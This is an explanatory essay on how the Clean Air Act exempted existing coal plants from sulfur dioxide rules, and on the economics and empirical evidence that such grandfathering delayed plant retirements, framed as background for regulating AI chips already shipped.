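# Exempting old power plants from Clean Air Act rules, and what it suggests for AI chips already shipped

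## Why US law treats old and new power plants differently

The Clean Air Act is the main US law on air pollution. The 1970 version first gave the federal government the power to limit emissions from newly built power plants and factories. Plants already in operation were largely exempt from those limits. Lawyers call it grandfathering when a new rule exempts what already exists. Economists have spent decades asking whether grandfathering can keep old equipment in use, since an owner who replaces an exempt plant must pay for pollution controls that the old plant didn't need. The same question arises for rules that would track newly made AI chips but not those already shipped.

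The word "grandfathering" dates from the Jim Crow era, when states set high barriers to voting but exempted people who had a grandparent who had been an eligible voter, a test that white citizens could generally meet and Black citizens could not. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022), an economic study of US coal plants, recounts that history and classes grandfathering as a type of vintage-differentiated regulation, which means any rule whose strictness depends on the age of the thing it covers. Grandfathering is the extreme form, in which old equipment faces no new requirement at all. US rules on vehicles, drinking water, drug approvals and buildings also make distinctions based on age.

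### Sulfur dioxide and the scrubber

Coal is usually 0.5 to 5 percent sulfur, and coal from the Appalachian and Illinois basins contains the most. When a power plant burns coal, the sulfur combines with oxygen to form sulfur dioxide, a gas that leaves through the smokestack. Even short exposure to sulfur dioxide is linked to asthma and bronchitis, and the gas contributes to acid rain and fine particles in the air. Power plants produced 64 percent of estimated US sulfur dioxide emissions in 1976.

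An owner can cut these emissions mainly by buying low-sulfur coal or by installing a scrubber, which removes sulfur dioxide from the exhaust gas. Low-sulfur coal needs no new equipment but tends to be expensive because the deposits lie in less convenient places.

Judge Patricia Wald described how scrubbers work in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, on emission limits for new coal plants. A wet scrubber sprays a slurry of lime or ground limestone and large quantities of water into the exhaust. The sulfur dioxide reacts with the slurry to form solids, mostly calcium sulfite and calcium sulfate, which the operator drains and disposes of as sludge. A dry scrubber, then the newer and less proven design, uses very little water. It sprays lime, soda ash or a similar chemical into the gas and catches the reacted sulfur in a baghouse, a set of large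 fabric filters.

A scrubber removes between 50 and 98 percent of the sulfur dioxide, depending on its type and how well the operator runs it. It is also among the most expensive things an owner can add to a coal plant. Bialek and colleagues cite a 2003 estimate by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal agency that administers the Act, that a wet scrubber on a 100-megawatt boiler costs $25 million to $150 million to install and $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run. William Bumpers, a lawyer who represented several coal plants, said in *Grandfathering Coal* (2016), a panel discussion with Revesz and others, that a scrubber for a 600-megawatt plant costs $500 million, or about $830 per kilowatt. That is near the middle of EPA's range of $250 to $1,500. A plant with a scrubber also burns about 2 percent more fuel for the same electricity, and the corrosive chemicals raise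 maintenance costs and can shorten the life of the boiler.

### The emission limits for new plants

EPA issued its first limits for large coal-fired generators in December 1971, under its New Source Performance Standards (NSPS). A new plant could emit no more than 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide for every million British thermal units (Btu) of heat from its fuel. The limit applied to plants whose construction began after August 17, 1971 (EPA, *Standards of Performance for Fossil-Fuel-Fired Steam Generators*, 2007). It covered units able to burn more than 250 million Btu of fuel an hour, which is 73 megawatts of heat going into the boiler. At the average efficiency of US coal plants in 1998, as given in the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality and Electricity* (2000), that much heat produces only about 24 megawatts of electricity, so very few plants that sold power fell below this threshold.

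Plant owners could meet the 1971 limit without a scrubber by burning low-sulfur coal. In 1976 the Sierra Club, an environmental group, and two chapters of the Navajo Tribe petitioned EPA for a much stricter standard that would cut sulfur dioxide by 90 percent, arguing that the technology had improved since 1971. Before EPA decided, Congress passed the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977, which ordered the agency to revise the standard within a year and to require a percentage reduction from what the coal would have emitted untreated.

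EPA proposed the new standard in September 1978 and finished it in June 1979. It kept the ceiling of 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu and added a sliding scale for how much a new plant had to remove. The requirement was 90 percent of the plant's potential sulfur dioxide, or 70 percent if its emissions were below 0.60 pounds per million Btu. The standard applies to plants whose construction, modification or reconstruction began after September 18, 1978, according to *Standards of Performance for Electric Utility Steam Generating Units* (2007) in the eCFR, the online text of the federal rules. Nobody in the 1981 court case disputed that, with the technology of the day, the 70 percent minimum required a scrubber on every new coal plant.

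A little arithmetic makes the difference between the two standards plain. A pound of sulfur yields two pounds of sulfur dioxide. Take coal that gives 12,000 Btu per pound, a reasonable round figure, so that a million Btu takes about 83 pounds of it. The least an owner had to remove then depends on the sulfur in the coal:

| Sulfur in the coal | Untreated emissions (lb per million Btu) | Minimum cut, 1971 standard | Minimum cut, 1979 standard |
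|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.8 | none | 70% |
| 1% | 1.7 | 28% | 70% |
| 3% | 5.0 | 76% | 88% |
| 5% | 8.3 | 86% | 90% |

The 1979 standard was only somewhat tighter than the old one for high-sulfur coal. The change was much larger for low-sulfur coal, because owners of new plants could no longer comply just by burning it and also had to build a scrubber.

Coal politics had a lot to do with the ceiling staying at 1.2 pounds. When EPA considered lowering it in early 1979, the National Coal Association warned that this would hurt producers of high-sulfur coal in the East, and Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia and President Carter joined the discussions that followed. EPA then concluded that a lower ceiling was technically feasible but would disrupt the coal market too much, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Upholds NSPS for Coal-Fired Plants* (1981). About 90 utilities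 and related organisations sued because they thought the standard was too strict, and environmental groups sued because they thought it was too lax. The D.C. Circuit upheld it in April 1981.

### The permit

The 1977 amendments also created New Source Review (NSR), which requires an owner to get a permit before building a large source of pollution or substantially modifying one. In 2000, NSR applied to any new source that could emit 100 tons a year of a major pollutant (the threshold was lower in some areas), and to any modification that would add 40 tons a year of sulfur dioxide. The applicant must show that the project will not cause or worsen a violation of the national air quality standards, which cap the concentration of each major pollutant in outdoor air.

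The permit's other requirements depend on the plant's location. Where the air meets the national standard, the plant must install the "best available control technology", which regulators determine case by case. Requirements are stricter in areas that fail the standard, called nonattainment areas. There, the plant must meet the lowest emission rate achievable for its type, and the owner must also obtain offsets, which are emission reductions elsewhere in the area that make up for the new pollution. Sulfur dioxide offsets cost between $6,000 and $7,667 per ton per year in 2001. The owner must also wait for the permit, which took an average of 496 days for new coal boilers between 2002 and 2014.

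Much of the economic literature treats the NSPS and NSR as one program. Bialek and colleagues attribute the percentage reduction, and therefore the scrubber requirement, to NSR. Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, likewise describe NSR as the program that made new plants install costly controls and exempted existing ones. Legally, the percentage reduction is part of the NSPS, a uniform national rule that applies according to when construction began. An NSR permit is decided plant by plant and also depends on location and tons emitted. Because the technology required by an NSR permit may never be weaker than the NSPS for the same pollutant, a new coal plant after 1978 needed a scrubber under either program. The confusion therefore does little harm to estimates of what the exemption was worth, but it is safer to read an "effect of NSR"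 in these studies as the combined effect of both programs.

### What an old plant escaped, and what still bound it

A coal plant in operation or under construction before August 17, 1971 had no federal limit under the NSPS on its sulfur dioxide emissions. It needed no scrubber, NSR permit or offsets as long as its owner did not modify it in a way that raised its emissions. A plant begun in, say, 1975 had to meet the limit of 1.2 pounds, but it could do so by burning low-sulfur coal and did not have to meet the percentage reduction requirement.

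Both old and new plants were regulated. The national air quality standards applied everywhere, and each state had to draw up a plan for meeting them, including any limits on existing plants that were needed. Some states capped sulfur dioxide emissions per million Btu, and others capped the sulfur content of the coal. The limits could vary with a boiler's size or location, and some states set separate limits for individual plants. State limits were mostly looser than the federal requirements for new plants, though in some states they were strict enough to be costly. From 1995, a national cap on sulfur dioxide emissions, with tradable allowances, also covered many old plants.

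People disagree about how much the state limits achieved. In the 2016 discussion, Bumpers stressed that the air quality standards had always applied to old plants despite the exemption, and that a plant contributing to a violation should have faced controls. He added that many uncontrolled plants were not contributing to a violation, so scrubbers on all of them would have been a waste. Jack Lienke, a lawyer who wrote a history of the exemption with the legal scholar Richard Revesz, accepted that Congress had counted on the air quality standards to deal with old plants. Leon Billings, a former chief of staff to Senator Edmund Muskie who had worked closely on the 1970 Act, had told Revesz the same thing in an interview.

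Lienke objected that the arrangement had not worked. States often lacked the money or the will to enforce their own limits, and in the few cases where they sued, courts extended the plants' deadlines. Some owners built taller smokestacks instead of cutting emissions. Because the standards apply to pollution at ground level, a tall stack improved the readings near the plant while the wind carried the sulfur dioxide into the next state. Congress restricted the practice in 1977 but never required owners to take down existing stacks. That year it also barred plants from contributing significantly to another state's violations, but EPA did not use that provision until 1996. The exemption therefore benefited owners more in practice than on paper, at least in lenient states.

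### How long Congress expected the old plants to last

Congress spared existing plants partly because it expected them to close soon. Engineers and utilities put the useful life of a coal plant at about 30 years, and many of the plants standing in 1970 were already close to that age. The expectation persisted in 1977, when about 200 coal-fired plants were more than twenty years old. At a hearing on NSR that year, Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee said he thought most of them would be "phased out of operation in the next 5 to 20 years", or by about 1997 (quoted by Bialek and colleagues from Revesz and Lienke's history).

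Some of the legislative record does not fit this picture. The parties to the 1981 case agreed that one purpose of the 1977 changes was to push new plants toward high-sulfur coal, leaving the cleaner coal for existing plants, where emissions were harder to control. According to the list of purposes in the D.C. Circuit opinion, this was expected to "allow old sources to operate longer". EPA saw a danger in that. When it explained in 1979 why it had not chosen a stricter standard, it wrote that higher costs might well have set back air quality nationally by "delaying the retirement of older, poorly controlled plants". Regulators were therefore familiar from the start with the idea that strict rules for new plants could prolong the life of old ones.

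Owners retired coal plants very slowly. Between 1989 and 1998, they closed 2,063 megawatts of coal-fired capacity out of roughly 300,000, or about 0.7 percent in ten years. In 1998 they closed only 2 megawatts. A fleet with evenly spread ages and a 30-year life would lose a third of its capacity in a decade. The US fleet's ages were not evenly spread, but no plausible age pattern explains so large a difference. By 2012, more than three-quarters of coal capacity had been in service for over 30 years and close to a fifth for over 50, according to Revesz and Lienke's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* in The Regulatory Review.

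Bialek and colleagues combined a federal survey of power plants with records from a Missouri regulator and estimated that over 40 percent of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018. Their estimate includes boilers that were nearly new in 1977, so it is not quite a test of Baker's forecast, which covered only plants already more than twenty years old. But even the youngest boiler counted was at least 41 years old by 2018, well past the 30 years that Congress had in mind.

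The survival of these plants does not by itself show that the exemption kept them running, since the 30-year estimate may have been wrong. As early as 1985, the Congressional Research Service observed that a power plant's lifespan was "relatively elastic" and that utilities had strong reasons to refurbish old plants because new ones cost so much to build. It thought environmental rules were only part of the explanation.

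## How an exemption can keep old equipment in use

The owner of an ageing power plant can keep paying for its fuel, staff and repairs, or replace it. The money spent building it is gone either way, so it doesn't affect the choice. A new plant usually gets more electricity from the same fuel and needs fewer repairs, but the owner also has to recover the cost of building it. The owner therefore does best to replace the old plant only when running it costs more than building and running a new one.

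A rule that requires scrubbers only on new plants makes replacing an old plant less attractive. As Revesz and Lienke explained in The Regulatory Review, a scrubber makes a new plant more expensive to build, and the cost of running the scrubber reduces the savings that made the new plant attractive. The old plant costs the same as before, so it stays the cheaper option for longer. Revesz and Lienke call this the old-plant effect; economists also call it new source bias.

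### A worked example

Suppose an old plant costs $30 per megawatt-hour (MWh) to run when the rule takes effect, and wear raises that cost by 50 cents each year. A new plant costs $42 per MWh without a scrubber and $50 with one, including construction. These are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, but the scrubber's $8 is realistic. A scrubber priced at $500 per kilowatt, well within EPA's range, adds a little over $8 per MWh if annual capital charges are a tenth of its price and the plant runs at 70 percent of capacity.

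Without the rule, the owner replaces the old plant in year 24, when its running cost reaches $42. With the rule, the owner waits until the cost reaches $50 in year 40, so the old plant runs for 16 extra years.

The exemption delays replacement by *s*/*g* years, where *s* is the extra cost that the rule puts on a new plant and *g* is the yearly rise in the old plant's running cost. Here that is 8 divided by 0.5, or 16 years. The price of a new plant without a scrubber determines when the owner would have replaced the old plant had there been no rule, but it doesn't affect the length of the delay.

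In this example, the old plant emits 20 pounds of sulfur dioxide per MWh, a new plant without a scrubber emits 12 pounds (roughly what the 1971 limit allowed), and a new plant with a scrubber emits 2 pounds. From year 24 to year 40, the owner runs the 20-pound plant instead of the 12-pound plant that would have replaced it without the rule. That adds 8 pounds a year for 16 years, or 128 pounds for every MWh of yearly output. From year 40, the plant with a scrubber emits 10 pounds a year less than the one the owner would otherwise have built. It takes 12.8 years to make up the 128 pounds, so the rule doesn't reduce total pollution until about year 53.

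The table gives the running totals and adds a third policy in which the old plant needs a scrubber too. This scrubber is also assumed to cost $8 per MWh and to remove the same share of the sulfur dioxide, which cuts the old plant's emissions to 3.3 pounds.

| Total sulfur dioxide (lb per MWh of yearly output) | By year 24 | By year 40 | By year 53 | By year 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scrubber rule | 480 | 672 | 828 | 912 |
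| Scrubbers on new plants only | 480 | 800 | 826 | 840 |
| Scrubbers on all plants | 80 | 112 | 138 | 152 |

Whether the exemption raises pollution therefore depends on the comparison. A rule with an exemption leads to more pollution than no rule at first, then less. Compared with the same rule without an exemption, it leads to more pollution from the first day. Studies of the Clean Air Act use both comparisons, so their results can look contradictory to a reader who doesn't notice which one each study uses.

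Under the third policy, the owner replaces the old plant in year 24, the same as with no rule, because the policy adds $8 per MWh to the cost of both the old plant and a new one. Adding a scrubber to an old plant often costs more than including one in a new design. If the retrofit cost $12 per MWh, the owner would replace the plant in year 16, earlier than with no rule. The law's effect on the replacement date depends on the difference between the costs it imposes on new plants and on old ones.

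The example leaves out interest and the aging of the plant built in year 24. It also counts a pound of pollution in year 50 the same as a pound in year 30. Anyone who gives more weight to earlier harm would put the break-even point later than year 53.

### Gruenspecht's analysis of cars

The economist Howard Gruenspecht first developed the theory for cars in a 1981 doctoral dissertation at Yale and published the main results in 1982. Federal emission standards applied to new cars, while the much dirtier cars already on the road were effectively exempt.

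Gruenspecht began with an owner deciding whether to repair a broken-down car. The owner will repair it if that costs less than the difference between the car's price in working order and its scrap value. If a working car of that age sells for $1,500 and the scrapyard pays $200, a repair is worthwhile up to $1,300. If stricter standards make new cars more expensive, some buyers turn to used ones, and the old car's price in working order might rise to $1,700. A $1,400 repair is then worthwhile, and a car that would have been scrapped stays on the road. This can happen even if the owner never considered buying a new car and knows nothing about emission standards.

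Gruenspecht estimated the effect by combining estimates of how new-car sales and scrapping respond to prices with an estimate of how much the 1981 standards for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides added to the cost of a car. Stavins (2005) summarises the results in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*. The standards cut new-car sales by 2 to 5 percent over five years. Over the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 percent higher than they would have been without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2 percent higher, while nitrogen oxides fell throughout. After six years all three pollutants were below the baseline, and by 1990 carbon monoxide was 4.5 percent below it and hydrocarbons 15 percent below. The pattern matches the worked example, but emissions fell below the baseline much sooner because cars wear out faster than power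 plants.

Jacobsen and van Benthem later measured the link between used-car prices and scrapping more directly in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*. They used US registration records and the way gasoline prices shift the relative value of models with low and high fuel economy. They found that a 1 percent rise in a used car's value lowers the rate at which owners scrap it by about 0.7 percent. About 14.5 percent of 19-year-old vehicles leave the register each year, so a 10 percent rise in their value would reduce that to roughly 13.4 percent. In a model of the US fleet, this response cancels 13 to 16 percent of the fuel savings expected from fuel-economy standards for new vehicles.

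The result is worst when a rule costs a lot and reduces pollution only a little. Suppose the standard in the worked example were stricter, so that the scrubber cost $12 instead of $8 and cut a new plant's pollution to 1 pound instead of 2. The owner would then keep the old plant until year 48, so pollution would stay higher for longer, and the rule wouldn't break even until about year 65.

Gruenspecht thought California was an example of this. The state planned to require that 4 to 10 percent of the cars sold by large manufacturers from 2003 run on batteries. In *Zero Emissions Vehicles a Dirty Little Secret*, a Resources magazine article from about the start of 2001, he argued that manufacturers would spread the cost over all new cars, reducing sales by 2 to 3 percent. New cars were already so clean that the mandate could remove little more pollution from them. He estimated that the older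 cars kept on the road would add 3 to 15 times as much pollution in 2010 as the mandate removed. His forecast relied on battery costs at the time, and the state was already considering a weaker mandate.

Standards for new equipment can still succeed overall. In *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (2023), Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues found that emissions per mile from new US vehicles had fallen by more than 99 percent since the 1960s and that the standards had caused at least half of the decline. The benefits of the standards of the 2000s and 2010s were 10 to 15 times their costs. Yet most of the remaining pollution came from vehicles more than 10 to 15 years old, which the standards barely affected. The researchers also formally proved Gruenspecht's result, showing under what conditions tighter standards for new vehicles lengthen the lives of used ones.

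### Why the effect does not need an owner who plans to rebuild

Stavins turned the argument into a general model of durable equipment, and returned to the subject in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006). A firm buys a machine that earns a fixed net revenue *NR* each year and needs more maintenance as it ages, at a cost *C*(*t*) in year *t*. The firm makes the most profit by retiring the machine at the age *T* where

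*NR* − *C*(*T*) = *r*Π.

Here *r* is the interest rate and Π is the present value of the profit from starting again with a new machine and replacing it forever after. The right-hand side is the yearly income the firm gives up by not starting again. The old machine is worth keeping as long as it earns more than that.

In a competitive market, new firms enter until Π is zero. The condition then simplifies, and owners run a machine until its maintenance costs as much as it earns. If a rule makes new machines more expensive, nobody will buy one until revenue per machine rises enough to cover the higher price, which in practice means the product's price goes up. Old machines earn the higher revenue too, so their owners can afford more maintenance and run them longer.

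This version applies more broadly than the worked example. A company that owns one old coal plant and will never build another still benefits when the rule raises costs for would-be competitors, because electricity prices have to rise further before anyone builds a new plant. Stavins adds that owners may also maintain their equipment better throughout its life, because they gain more from making it last.

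Power plants suit the theory unusually well because they wear out and go out of date slowly. In the formula, *g* is small, so the delay *s*/*g* is long. In his survey, Stavins accepts that stricter rules for new plants should eventually reduce pollution, but warns that the "short term" in which pollution may rise is very long for such equipment.

### Three channels

Delaying retirement is only one way an exemption can add to pollution. Bialek and colleagues split the effect on coal boilers into three channels, which is useful because each channel responds to a different part of a scrubber's cost.

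The first way an exemption can keep old equipment in use is by delaying its retirement, as already described. In deciding when to retire a plant, the owner weighs the full cost of installing and running the scrubber, along with any offsets and permit delays that come with a new plant.

Old plants may also run for more hours each year. Utilities and grid operators generally use the plants with the lowest running costs first and turn to others as demand rises. Once a plant is built, the construction cost of its scrubber no longer affects this order, but the cost of the extra fuel, chemicals and maintenance does. A new plant would normally be cheaper to run than an old one, but a scrubber may make it more expensive. A utility with both can then save money by running the old plant at full capacity and turning the new one down when demand is low at night. This can happen as soon as new plants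 with scrubbers are operating, even if the old plant is decades from retirement.

The third channel is a higher emission rate, since an exempt plant has no scrubber and may burn coal with more sulfur. Congress chose to let old plants emit more per MWh, whereas the other two channels are side effects of the exemption. Old plants would emit at this higher rate even if the exemption changed neither how long they stayed open nor how many hours they ran.

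The plants in the worked example give a sense of scale. Take one megawatt of old capacity that runs 5,000 hours a year.

| Channel | Change in one year | Extra sulfur dioxide (lb) |
|---|---|---|
| Later retirement | 5,000 MWh at 20 lb instead of 2 lb | 90,000 |
| More hours | 500 additional MWh at 20 lb instead of 2 lb | 9,000 |
| Higher emission rate | 5,000 MWh at 20 lb instead of 3.3 lb | about 83,000 |

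The first and third rows cannot both apply to the same plant in the same year. The first applies if the plant would have closed without the exemption, and the third applies if it would have stayed open with a scrubber.

Bialek and colleagues compare the actual law with one that applied New Source Review to every boiler from 1977. They assume that coal plants would have produced the same total amount of electricity either way, so each hour of operation an exempt boiler loses goes to one with a scrubber. They point out that this assumption probably understates the effect. If every coal boiler had needed a scrubber, coal power would have been more expensive and would probably have lost some of its market to other fuels.

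### The exemption as an asset

An exemption is worth what the plant's owner would pay to keep it. In the worked example, the exempt plant makes electricity for $42 per MWh in year 24, while the owner's next best option costs $50. The $8 saving shrinks as the plant wears out and reaches zero in year 40. Ignoring interest, the savings over those 16 years add up to $64 for each MWh of yearly output, or just under $200 million for a 500-megawatt plant running at 70 percent of capacity.

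If a scrubber costs twice as much, the exemption is worth four times as much, because the exempt owner saves twice as much in the first year and keeps saving for twice as many years. By year 32, halfway through the extra 16 years, three quarters of the exemption's value is gone.

Heutel (2010), in *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, modeled US power plants with an exemption that an owner keeps from year to year but loses by replacing the plant. Each year the owner chooses whether to replace the plant, whether to add a scrubber, which coal to buy and how much fuel to burn, taking all future profits into account. The exemption is worth the difference in expected profit between an exempt plant and an otherwise identical plant without the exemption. When Heutel simulated a weaker standard for new plants, the exemption lost some of its value and owners built more new boilers.

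Investors also seem to have valued lenient treatment. Lange and Linn (2008), in *Bush v. Gore and the effect of New Source Review*, studied share prices around the 2000 presidential election, when investors expected George W. Bush to interpret the rules on modifying old plants more narrowly than Al Gore would. The price changes implied that the average boiler was worth $38 million more under Bush. That figure covers only the difference between a looser and a stricter reading of those rules, so it doesn't estimate the value of the whole exemption.

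The exemption delays retirement because the owner can't move it to a new plant. Stavins describes it as "a value that cannot be transferred", although someone who buys the old plant gets the exemption with it. The tradable sulfur dioxide allowances of the 1990s worked differently. The government gave existing plants many of these allowances free, based on how much fuel they had burned between 1985 and 1987. Owners went on receiving them even after closing a plant, so they didn't need to keep it open to protect them. These free allowances were also a form of grandfathering and may have been worth a lot of money, but Bialek and colleagues think they probably had no effect on when plants closed.

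For the same reason, it matters whether an owner can renew the equipment without losing the exemption. If refurbishing the plant in the example lowered its running cost by $5 per MWh, after accounting for the cost of the work, the plant could stay open another ten years. *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (Nash and Revesz, 2007) argues that owners have a stronger incentive to keep old plants open when they can modernise them and keep the exemption. The Clean Air Act's rule on modified plants was meant to prevent this.

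Owners also have reason to defend such an asset. Revesz and Lienke note that owners of exempt plants kept lobbying to preserve and increase their advantage long after Congress granted it. According to Stavins, companies with no plans to expand gain the most, because strict rules for new plants hold back their competitors but cost these companies nothing.

### When the effect is small

By the same reasoning, an exemption should make little difference when new plants can comply cheaply. If the rule added $1 per MWh to the cost of a new plant instead of $8, the delay in the example would shrink from 16 years to two. The effect also shrinks if old plants face costly rules of their own, because it depends only on the difference between new and old plants' compliance costs. A strict state limit on an old plant can therefore remove much of the advantage of the federal exemption.

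Fast technical progress also shortens the delay. Suppose the cost of a new plant falls by $1.50 a year while the running cost of the old one rises by 50 cents. The gap then closes by $2 a year, and the scrubber rule postpones replacement by only four years, from year 6 to year 10. The pace of progress therefore matters when applying the model to AI chips. But progress shortens the delay only if it makes new equipment cheaper or more productive. If new plants only become cleaner, the owner has no added reason to buy one, and each year of delay does more harm. Stavins lists this kind of progress among the conditions that make age-based rules most likely to backfire.

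An exemption also has little effect on an owner who wasn't going to replace the equipment. In the worked example, it doesn't affect retirement for the first 24 years, because the plant would have stayed open anyway. The cost of a new plant matters little in a region with more power plants than it needs, because nobody there is about to build one. Old plants there close when the electricity price no longer covers their running costs.

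Sometimes the owner would replace the plant with something that the rule hardly affects. If a gas plant could supply the same electricity for $44 per MWh and needed no scrubber, the owner of the old coal plant would switch in year 28 instead of year 40. Such alternatives also mean that delaying replacement may not increase pollution. In Heutel's simulations, a stricter standard led to fewer new boilers but did not increase emissions, because most of the boilers that owners decided not to build would have burned coal, which is much dirtier than oil or gas.

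Finally, owners may expect the exemption to end. If the old plant in the example had to install a scrubber in year 30, its cost would rise by $8, from $45 to $53 per MWh. The owner would replace it that year, after a delay of six years instead of 16. Bialek and colleagues observe that an old plant without controls is especially exposed to any later rule that comes without an exemption, because compliance may be very hard. Even if such a rule is uncertain, an owner who takes the risk seriously will expect less profit from the old plant and will be less willing to pay for major repairs.

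## What happened to exempt coal boilers

The most direct evidence on these predictions comes from a study of coal boilers that Bialek and colleagues published in the Journal of the Association of Environmental and Resource Economists in 2025. They estimate that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent, and kept it running for about 1,150 more hours a year. They put the harm from the extra sulfur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year.

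If the exemption's 2.4-point reduction in the annual retirement rate was a 60 percent cut, exempt boilers retired at about 1.6 percent a year, compared with about 4 percent without the exemption. At those rates, 72 of every 100 boilers would still be in service after 20 years with the exemption, and 44 without it. Exempt boilers also ran 48 more days a year than they would have otherwise.

The 2022 working paper took the same basic approach and reached the same conclusion, but the numbers changed a good deal before publication:

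| Effect of the exemption | 2022 working paper | 2025 article |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of retiring in a given year | 1.5 points lower | 2.4 points lower |
| Running time per year | about 787 hours more | about 1,150 hours more |
| Highest yearly damage from sulfur dioxide | $65 billion | $2.5 billion |

Both versions also found that exempt boilers emitted more sulfur dioxide for each hour they ran. The working paper put the difference at 2.05 pounds per megawatt of capacity per hour.

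The earlier version's 84 percent reduction in the retirement rate looks larger than the later 60 percent only because it uses a different baseline. Bialek and colleagues compared the earlier estimate of 1.5 points with the average retirement rate in their sample, about 1.8 percent a year. Compared with the higher rate that boilers would have had without the exemption, the earlier estimate is a reduction of roughly 45 percent.

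### The boilers and the state rules

A power plant can have several boilers of different ages, so Bialek and colleagues followed individual boilers. They used annual federal surveys to assemble records on 1,238 coal boilers at 429 plants between 1985 and 2017. They counted 542 boilers as retired, either because the owner reported them permanently retired or because they dropped out of the survey. Their data on operating hours and emissions came from EPA's continuous monitors, which have taken hourly readings at most coal plants since 1995.

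EPA has no complete list of exempt boilers, and its records are patchy and sometimes contradictory. Bialek and colleagues therefore used the legal cutoff, which exempted large utility boilers if construction began before September 18, 1978. The surveys give the year a boiler began generating, which can be many years after construction began. The researchers assumed that any large boiler that started up after 1988 was not exempt. For utility boilers that started up between 1981 and 1988, they looked for each construction date individually, asking state environmental departments and in some cases the plants.

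They also built the first dataset of state sulfur dioxide rules for this kind of study. Without it, a strict state limit on an old boiler could hide much of the advantage of the federal exemption. They compared EPA summaries from the 1970s with state codes from the 2000s and today, and where these disagreed, they tried to work out when the rule had changed. States usually capped emissions or the sulfur content of coal, but some limits set a concentration in the exhaust or depended on the height of the smokestack, and the researchers could not always convert one form into another.

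The working paper left out four states. The rules in California and Ohio were too complicated to code, and the air quality regions in Maine and Pennsylvania did not follow county lines. Leaving out Ohio and Pennsylvania matters more because they are major coal states, while California and Maine burn little coal. The published article probably omits less, since the files Bialek and colleagues released with it include boilers matched by hand to air quality regions in Pennsylvania and Maine.

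### Why the raw figures point the other way

A simple comparison of the two groups seems to contradict the theory. Exempt boilers ran for fewer hours and were far more likely to have retired:

| | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Number of boilers | 1,030 | 192 |
| Average age | 37 years | 12 years |
| Average capacity | 251 MW | 497 MW |
| Hours run per year | 6,072 | 7,104 |
| Retired during the period | 51% | 14% |
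| Sulfur dioxide per million Btu | 1.03 lb | 0.35 lb |

The first two differences explain most of this. The average exempt boiler was 25 years older and half the size. Old boilers break down more often, and utilities tend to run their large modern units around the clock. We would expect a 12-year-old boiler to outlast a 37-year-old one, whether or not the older one was exempt. The exemption extended a boiler's life only if the boiler lasted longer than one of the same age and size would have lasted without it.

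Grouping the boilers by the decade in which they started up gives a first hint that the exemption kept old boilers running longer. Among boilers that started before 1983, nearly all of which were exempt, each younger group was more likely to still be running in 2014, as one would expect. But boilers from 1983 to 1992, most of which had to have scrubbers, were slightly less likely to still be running than those from the decade before, although they were ten years younger. Boilers from 1993 to 2002 were only slightly more likely to still be running than those from 1973 to 1982.

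The emission figures fit the theory without any such adjustment, since exempt boilers emitted about three times as much as non-exempt ones for the same heat. Their average of 1.03 pounds was still below the 1.2 pounds that the 1971 standard allowed new plants. The readings begin in 1997, by which time many owners had switched to low-sulfur coal or added scrubbers because the national cap had put a price on emissions.

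### The regression

To compare like with like, Bialek and colleagues used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. They ran it separately for survival, hours and emission rate. Leaving out the routine controls, the equation is

*y* = β₁*X* + β₂*A* + β₃*XA* + β₄*L* + β₅*XL* + β₆*S* + β₇*XS* + controls.

*X* is 1 for an exempt boiler and 0 for any other, and *A* is 1 if the boiler is in a nonattainment area. *L* measures how strict the boiler's other emission limits are, using either the state limit or the 1971 federal standard, whichever is tighter. *S* is the boiler's capacity. The products let the effect of the exemption vary from boiler to boiler, so that for any one boiler it equals

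β₁ + β₃*A* + β₅*L* + β₇*S*.

The regressions control for the boiler's age, type of owner, state, year and the price of emission allowances. Those for survival and hours also control for growth in electricity demand and the price of gas relative to coal. Because it controls for age, the survival regression in effect tests whether exempt boilers retired less often than their age would predict.

The sulfur content of the coal needed special treatment in the regression. It had to be included because the price of emission allowances affects boilers that burn high-sulfur coal more, but owners choose their coal partly with retirement in mind. An owner who expects to close an inefficient boiler soon will buy low-sulfur coal to avoid paying for a scrubber, while the owner of an efficient boiler may install a scrubber and burn high-sulfur coal. Low-sulfur coal could then appear to cause retirements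 when expected retirements had led owners to choose it.

Bialek and colleagues dealt with this by using an instrument, a variable that affects the coal an owner buys but not, as far as anyone can tell, the owner's other reasons for closing a boiler. Coal is expensive to transport, so plants tend to burn coal from nearby. The researchers predicted the sulfur in each plant's coal from the average sulfur content of coal from every producing county, giving nearer counties more weight. For the published article, they also used maps of railways and waterways.

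The instrument solves the problem with coal, but not the harder problem that the exemption itself isn't random. For the smallest boilers, using the instrument made little difference to the estimate for hours, which went from 2,534 to 2,531, but raised the estimate for yearly survival from 2.6 to 3.2 points.

### Which boilers gained most

The averages hide large differences between boilers. The working paper's main results, which cover boilers owned by private utilities and by commercial and industrial firms, start from a very small boiler in an area with clean air and no other sulfur limits:

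| | Hours per year | Yearly survival (points) | Emissions (lb per MW per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on that boiler | +2,531 | +3.2 | +3.9 |
| Change in the effect for each extra 100 MW | −194 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Change in the effect in a nonattainment area | −1,901 | −4.9 | −2.8 |

Exemption has a smaller effect on operating hours at larger boilers, probably because they run most of the time anyway. The effect on emissions also shrinks with size, but the reason is less clear. Bialek and colleagues suggest that scrubbers are better value on large boilers, so owners of large exempt boilers may have installed them voluntarily to save on allowances. The estimate of how the effect on survival changes with size is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

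When the researchers added boilers owned by cooperatives, cities, states and the federal government, the effect on hours fell by almost half. Public owners may care less about costs. The researchers may also have misclassified more of these boilers, since they were less sure which rules applied to them.

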